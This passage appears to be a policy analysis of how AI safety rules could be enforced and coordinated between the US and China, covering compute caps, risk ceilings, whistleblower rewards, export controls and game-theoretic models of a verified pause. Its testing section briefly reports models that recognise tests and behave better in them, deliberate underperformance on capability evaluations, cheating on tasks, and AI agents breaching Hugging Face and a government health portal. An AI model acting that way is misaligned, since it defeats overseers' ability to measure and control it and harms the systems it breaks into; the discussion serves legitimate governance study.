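| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | How the developer classifies its compute, and its published safety research |
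| Minimum safety share, taken from customers' compute | The same |
| Pause on capability research only | That capability research stops and safety compute does safety research |
| Risk ceiling | The hazard itself, as third parties assess it |

A pause that requires all compute to serve customers is the simplest rule to check, because any training breaks it. Allowing safety research to continue makes the pause more useful, but regulators would again have to decide which work qualifies. Under the lag, auditors would have to decide whether a model's activity counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this, but warns that exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research could make the rule easier to game.

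### Testing models that recognise tests

A regulator can easily check whether a developer published a safety framework or ran a required test. To enforce a required level of safety, it also needs test results it can trust. Evaluations in 2026 found that some models detect when they are being tested, so they may behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

Developers could also train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the same kind of task to bring out hidden ability, and by using AI systems to search the developer's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

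Scores also depend on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. It scores 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 62.5 percent if evaluators discard those tasks. A rule for models that score above 60 percent would cover this model only under the last two methods. Counting cheating as success overstates how well the model does the intended work, but ignoring it could hide a dangerous ability to get around controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were mainly trying to find out how a scorer worked.

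Accident reports can reveal problems that tests miss, but only if developers have to file them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that the EU's reporting duty depends on a single definition and that its scope is legally uncertain.

### Agreeing on the hazard

To enforce a risk ceiling, a regulator must estimate the hazard, meaning the probability of a catastrophe in a given period, which nobody can measure directly. If the hazard is 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe is 89 percent. If it is 5 percent a month, the chance is still 54 percent. A year without a catastrophe is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at the lower hazard, so it is weak evidence that a developer is keeping to a 1 percent ceiling.

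The AI Futures Project proposes having several outside assessors estimate each company's risk for a coming period, then taking a weighted average with the same weights for every company. Suppose three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.2, 1 and 6 percent. With equal weights the average is 2.4 percent, so the one high estimate would put the company over a 1 percent ceiling. If the government used the middle estimate instead, the company would comply. The law would have to specify the method in advance, because otherwise each side would argue for the one that suited it.

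Companies would also press assessors to lower their estimates, and the AI Futures Project concedes that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. Assessors who give in are difficult to expose, because even a badly wrong estimate may never be disproved.

### Evaluators, employees and regulators' staff

Outside evaluators could learn much more if they worked inside the company. The AI Futures Project would give outside assessors the same access as employees. Nuclear power offers a precedent. According to Scher, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear plant since 1978.

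METR examined the Hugging Face break-in only after it happened. An embedded evaluator might have seen the warnings beforehand, but OpenAI's own staff saw them and continued testing. An evaluator would therefore also need the expertise to understand such warnings and the authority to report them to a regulator. Evaluators who spend years at one company may come to share its view of the risks, which is a reason to rotate them.

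Employees are another source of evidence. Suppose 50 people know about a violation and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is 64 percent. If only five people know, the chance is 10 percent. As AI systems take over more research, fewer people may know what a company is doing. Scher notes, however, that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal objections than monitoring employees closely.

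Rewards could encourage more people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, a $1.2 billion EU fine would pay a whistleblower $120 million to $360 million, while California's maximum penalty of $1 million would pay at most $300,000. Small penalties therefore weaken detection as well as deterrence. Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different parts of a company regularly sign statements that the company is doing no prohibited research.

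Enforcement also requires a body that can act on this information. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that five of nine dedicated AI regulators, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers. It also found that 27 of 39 absolute prohibitions specified no way to detect violations.

OpenAI itself calls for public institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and track its capabilities, which would require staff. If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year including support, the $10 million that Congress allowed for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would pay for 25 evaluators. That is enough to place five at each of five developers, with nobody left for the Center's other work.

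### How the instruments compare

The table ranks five instruments, where 1 is the most favourable in each column. The ranks are judgements, and the order could change if tests or monitoring improved.

| Instrument | Information needed | Cost of error | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | 1: chips and hours of use | 2: developers pay too much or too little | 1: hard to hide large purchases, but computing can move abroad |
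| Compute cap | 2: location and use of large clusters | 3: dangerous training continues, or useful training stops | 2: hard at large sites, easier with small ones or better algorithms |
| Safety subsidy | 3: which research improves safety | 1: mostly wasted money | 5: developers can relabel other work |
| Safety standard | 4: how models behave outside tests | 4: an unsafe model appears safe | 4: developers can prepare models for known tests |
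| Risk ceiling | 5: the hazard itself | 5: officials approve a high risk of catastrophe | 3: assessors see a great deal but face pressure |

The compute tax is the easiest instrument to enforce, but in the earlier example it helped only if safety research was exempt. To grant that exemption, regulators would have to determine which work counts as safety research, as they would for a subsidy.

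## Coordination between countries

A rule that binds every American developer leaves foreign developers free to continue, and this can change which rule is best. *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's companion paper on verified restraint, adds a foreign rival to his takeoff model. The rival starts six months behind, races at full speed and builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader.

The common rule that served the developers best when there was no rival country put 0.06 percent of compute into capability research and carried a 6 percent probability of catastrophe. A leading country that moves this slowly loses its lead to a rival after about 14 months. The best constant share that keeps the lead is 2.5 percent of compute, which gives a 57 percent probability that one of the two countries causes a catastrophe, compared with 80 percent if both race.

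### Best shots, weakest links and mutual restraint

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public goods differ in how people's contributions combine. The benefit to everyone may depend on the total effort, on the largest single effort (the "best shot") or on the smallest (the "weakest link"). If each household on a low island maintains its own stretch of dyke, for example, the island's protection depends on the lowest stretch. Scott Barrett applied these types to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) and added mutual restraint, where countries provide the good by all refraining from something.

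| Type | Example outside AI | Closest match in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering a new safety method |
| Total effort | Cutting greenhouse gases | Routine safety research, such as searching many models for flaws |
| Weakest link | Eradicating smallpox | Safety standards, if one careless developer can endanger everyone |
| Mutual restraint | Not testing nuclear weapons | Pauses and compute caps |

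A best-shot good may need no treaty. Suppose a safety method costs $10 billion to find and is worth $30 billion to the United States and $50 billion to everyone else. The United States gains by paying for it alone. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call actors in this position a "privileged group". With a total-effort good, countries are tempted to leave the work to others. If a unit of effort costs one country $10 billion and is worth $3 billion to each of five countries, including the one that pays, no country makes the effort, although the five together would gain $5 billion after costs.

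Safety standards are only roughly a weakest-link good, because care in one country still helps when another is careless. Suppose a careful country has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 40 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the combined chance is 46 percent. Cutting the careful country's risk to 1 percent lowers the combined chance only to 41 percent, while cutting the careless country's risk to 10 percent lowers it to 19 percent. The careful country may therefore do more for its own safety by giving its safety methods to the careless one than by further improving its own precautions.

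### Slowing down alone

Leakage is development that moves abroad, or that a rival takes up, when a country restrains its own developers. Climate economists measure leakage as the increase in emissions abroad divided by the reduction at home. By the same measure, if a compute cap removes 100 units of training in one country and 40 reappear elsewhere, leakage is 40 percent. The leakage rate may be higher for risk than for training if developers elsewhere take fewer precautions.

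Governments can try to stop companies from moving abroad. President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he would penalise companies that build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). But a rival country that already has its own developers can take the lead without any company moving.

The AI Futures Project judges that the United States leads China by four to eight months. Epoch AI's estimate from early 2026 is similar: Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The project also thinks China would need about 12 months to catch up if American developers halted, because a follower learns from the leader and runs out of things to copy as it gets closer. In a simplified version of Gan's model, the catch-up time is

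T = ln(1 + u)/δ,

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up imply that u is about 3.9, so copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured this share. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in six months, and a safe American pause could last only half as long.

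The next table shows what several American policies would achieve in Gan's model if the rival raced at full speed. In the middle column, the first country to finish the takeoff period ends the danger in both countries, for example by a defensive intervention. In the last column, each country's danger continues until it finishes its own takeoff.

| Policy in the leading country | Probability of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Probability if both countries must finish |
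|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5 percent of compute for capability research, 25 percent for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25 percent for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Lag on the models used for research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The AI Futures Project preferred the risk ceiling among its domestic options. In Gan's model, the ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe if the leading country has no rival but raises it if there is one. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when its models are already dangerous, and this lets the rival nearly catch up. Both countries spend longer with their most dangerous models. An early pause avoids this because it delays the leader while its models are still weak.

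The last column is a serious problem for any plan that relies on US policy alone. If success in the United States would not make Chinese systems safe, even the best of these policies leaves a very high risk.

### Sharing safety research without a treaty

Supporters of funding can argue that published research avoids this difficulty, since no country has to trust another before reading a paper. This is true of the discovery, which is a best-shot good because one country's success can benefit all. But protection also depends on developers applying the research, so the weakest link, the developer that applies it least, matters too.

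Gan tests what happens if the rival adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, in the case where both countries must finish before the danger ends:

| Policy in the leading country | Rival adopts none of the leader's safety progress | Rival adopts half |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 99% | 94% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 94% | 47% |
| 7.7 percent of compute for capability research, 25 percent for safety | 90% | 35% |

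Sharing safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 5 percentage points if the leader races, but by about 50 if it slows down. A racing leader spends 5 percent of its compute on safety and finishes in 18 months, so it has little research to share. A much larger safety programme might reduce the risk more even in a race, but these results suggest that research and restraint each make the other more useful. They also show that restraint can greatly reduce the risk without a treaty, provided that the rival adopts the research.

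A rival has little reason to adopt a method that slows its models or takes compute away from training. A Chinese developer might also suspect that monitoring software from an American company contains a hidden weakness, though open code would make this easier to check.

Sharing can also help a rival build more capable systems. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety measures advance capabilities, and that others need advanced capabilities to work. In the simplified model, publications that made copying 10 percent faster would shorten the 12-month catch-up time by about 0.6 months, while doubling the speed of copying would shorten it to about eight months. A government could therefore reasonably publish research that reveals a little about capabilities, but it would have reason to withhold details of how to train the leading models.

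### What governments had agreed by December 2026

AI accidents already cross borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal.

The United States and China have agreed to talk about such dangers. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping decided to start a government dialogue on AI, a Chinese spokesman confirmed in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say in its announcement when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

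Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November. Bessent had said earlier in the month he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

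None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel could still be useful, but it depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. The American state laws may not require a developer to report such a break-in unless it does severe harm.

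A wider agreement looks distant. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, while Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the two countries can agree on.

Some countries work together through their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya but not China, founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024. The network has run joint tests and compared methods. This helps its members contribute to a total-effort good, one whose supply depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, but the network has no power to give developers orders.

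*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter from AI company employees, asks for international tools. This request reflects the problem of leakage, since an option to slow down is much more useful if other countries can slow down too and can check that everyone does.

### Controlling a rival's chips

Export controls let a government slow a rival without the rival's consent. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

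Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, a form of leakage. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tried to stop this with a new rule that requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

In Gan's model, such controls delay the rival modestly. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. If the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer, the probability of catastrophe falls from 29 to 24 percent. Halving the speed of copying lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months and lowers the probability to 18 percent. Gan doesn't estimate the cost of either measure, so these results don't rank the policies, but they suggest that protecting models and research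 from theft may matter as much as controlling chips.

Controls may also give China more reason to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while trying to do so, though he thought they were many years behind. Two days before the leaders met, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. The controls therefore give the United States more time to negotiate an agreement, but may make China less willing to sign one.

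### Whether a shared danger can enforce an agreement

If a catastrophe would destroy both countries, neither may want to break an agreement that prevents it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for a moratorium on superintelligence. In the paper's model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while pausing carries none but lowers a country's chance of winning.

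A simplified version with two equal countries shows the argument. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe costs C. If both countries pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it expects

0.85 − 0.15C.

This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 2.3. A country that considers catastrophe more than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good will therefore keep pausing as long as the other does.

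A country may still race if it expects the other to. Suppose that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. The risk is then 15 percent whether one country races or both do, so a country that joins its rival in racing gains a chance of winning without adding to the risk. Both countries racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, and assurance that the other will pause matters more than penalties. If every racing system can cause a catastrophe, the risk when both race is about 28 percent, and pausing is better even against a racing rival once C is above about 2.8.

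Roussel and colleagues find that racing is hardest to avoid when countries are nearly level. They argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI, and they cite open letters and opinion polls. Such letters and polls are weak evidence of the views of the few leaders who would decide. Trump called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, but said after the trip that it "may be too super".

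Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American decision to race could turn China into the rival that the United States meant to defeat. They also warn that a race could lead to war, because governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and each side might overestimate its chances.

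Gan starts from the opposite assumption. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Each country therefore does better by advancing, whatever the other does, even though a catastrophe would destroy everything of value to both.

The two cases differ mainly in their numbers. Gan assumes that an advance by one country alone carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If this risk were above 34 percent and his other figures stayed the same, neither country would gain by breaking a mutual pause. Governments that disagree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether the agreement needs enforcement.

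Greater danger can make enforcement harder. Gan's agreement relies on a threat to resume development if the other side cheats. In his takeoff model, a race carries an 80 percent risk, so the leader would rather let a cheater proceed than race against it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause.

### How long a verified pause can last

Monitoring can hold an agreement together if inspectors usually find cheating while the other country still has time to respond. Let w be that response time in months, and m the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme. They discover it in time with probability

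1 − exp(−mw).

With Gan's payoffs, cheating stops being profitable when mw is at least 0.383. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperation, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27m, so neither will accept an m above about 0.056 a month. The response time w must therefore be at least 6.9 months to deter cheating.

If a rival starts cheating at the beginning of a pause, the leader has 12 months before the rival catches up. That falls to 8.6 months if the cheating starts after a year, and to 5.7 months if it starts after two. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. The agreement stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months, although neither country has visibly broken it.

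| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, near the end of the planned 36-month pause |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The rival has as much compute as the leader | Never |

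The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. On these numbers, a pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips. Export controls could help by keeping the rival's compute below the leader's.

Gan's payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and his result depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. If the rival cheated for the full 36 months without any response, it would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still finish the takeoff period first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have little reason to fear this kind of cheating.

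### What countries would have to show each other

Under Plan A, each country would declare its compute, let inspectors count its chips, and train models only in audited data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a smaller first step, in which the two governments would tell each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. This would prepare the way for inspections and help each country judge when restraint is necessary.

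The openness needed to prove compliance can also make a country less secure. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that this is why arms control is rare. A list of data centres would help a rival plan cyberattacks or air strikes, and an inspector who reads training records may learn how to build the model. Gan's game includes only the resources that monitoring uses, so it may understate the drawbacks of an agreement. Negotiators would also have to agree on who inspects. Scher mentions a technical body with staff from several signatory countries, and notes that the choice of inspectors affects both security and political support.

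A secret programme might also be small. In Gan's calibration, the rival's own research moves only as fast as it would with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, and the rest of its progress comes from copying the leader's ideas. A government might be able to hide much larger sites too, so satellites and sales records alone may not give either country enough assurance to keep pausing.
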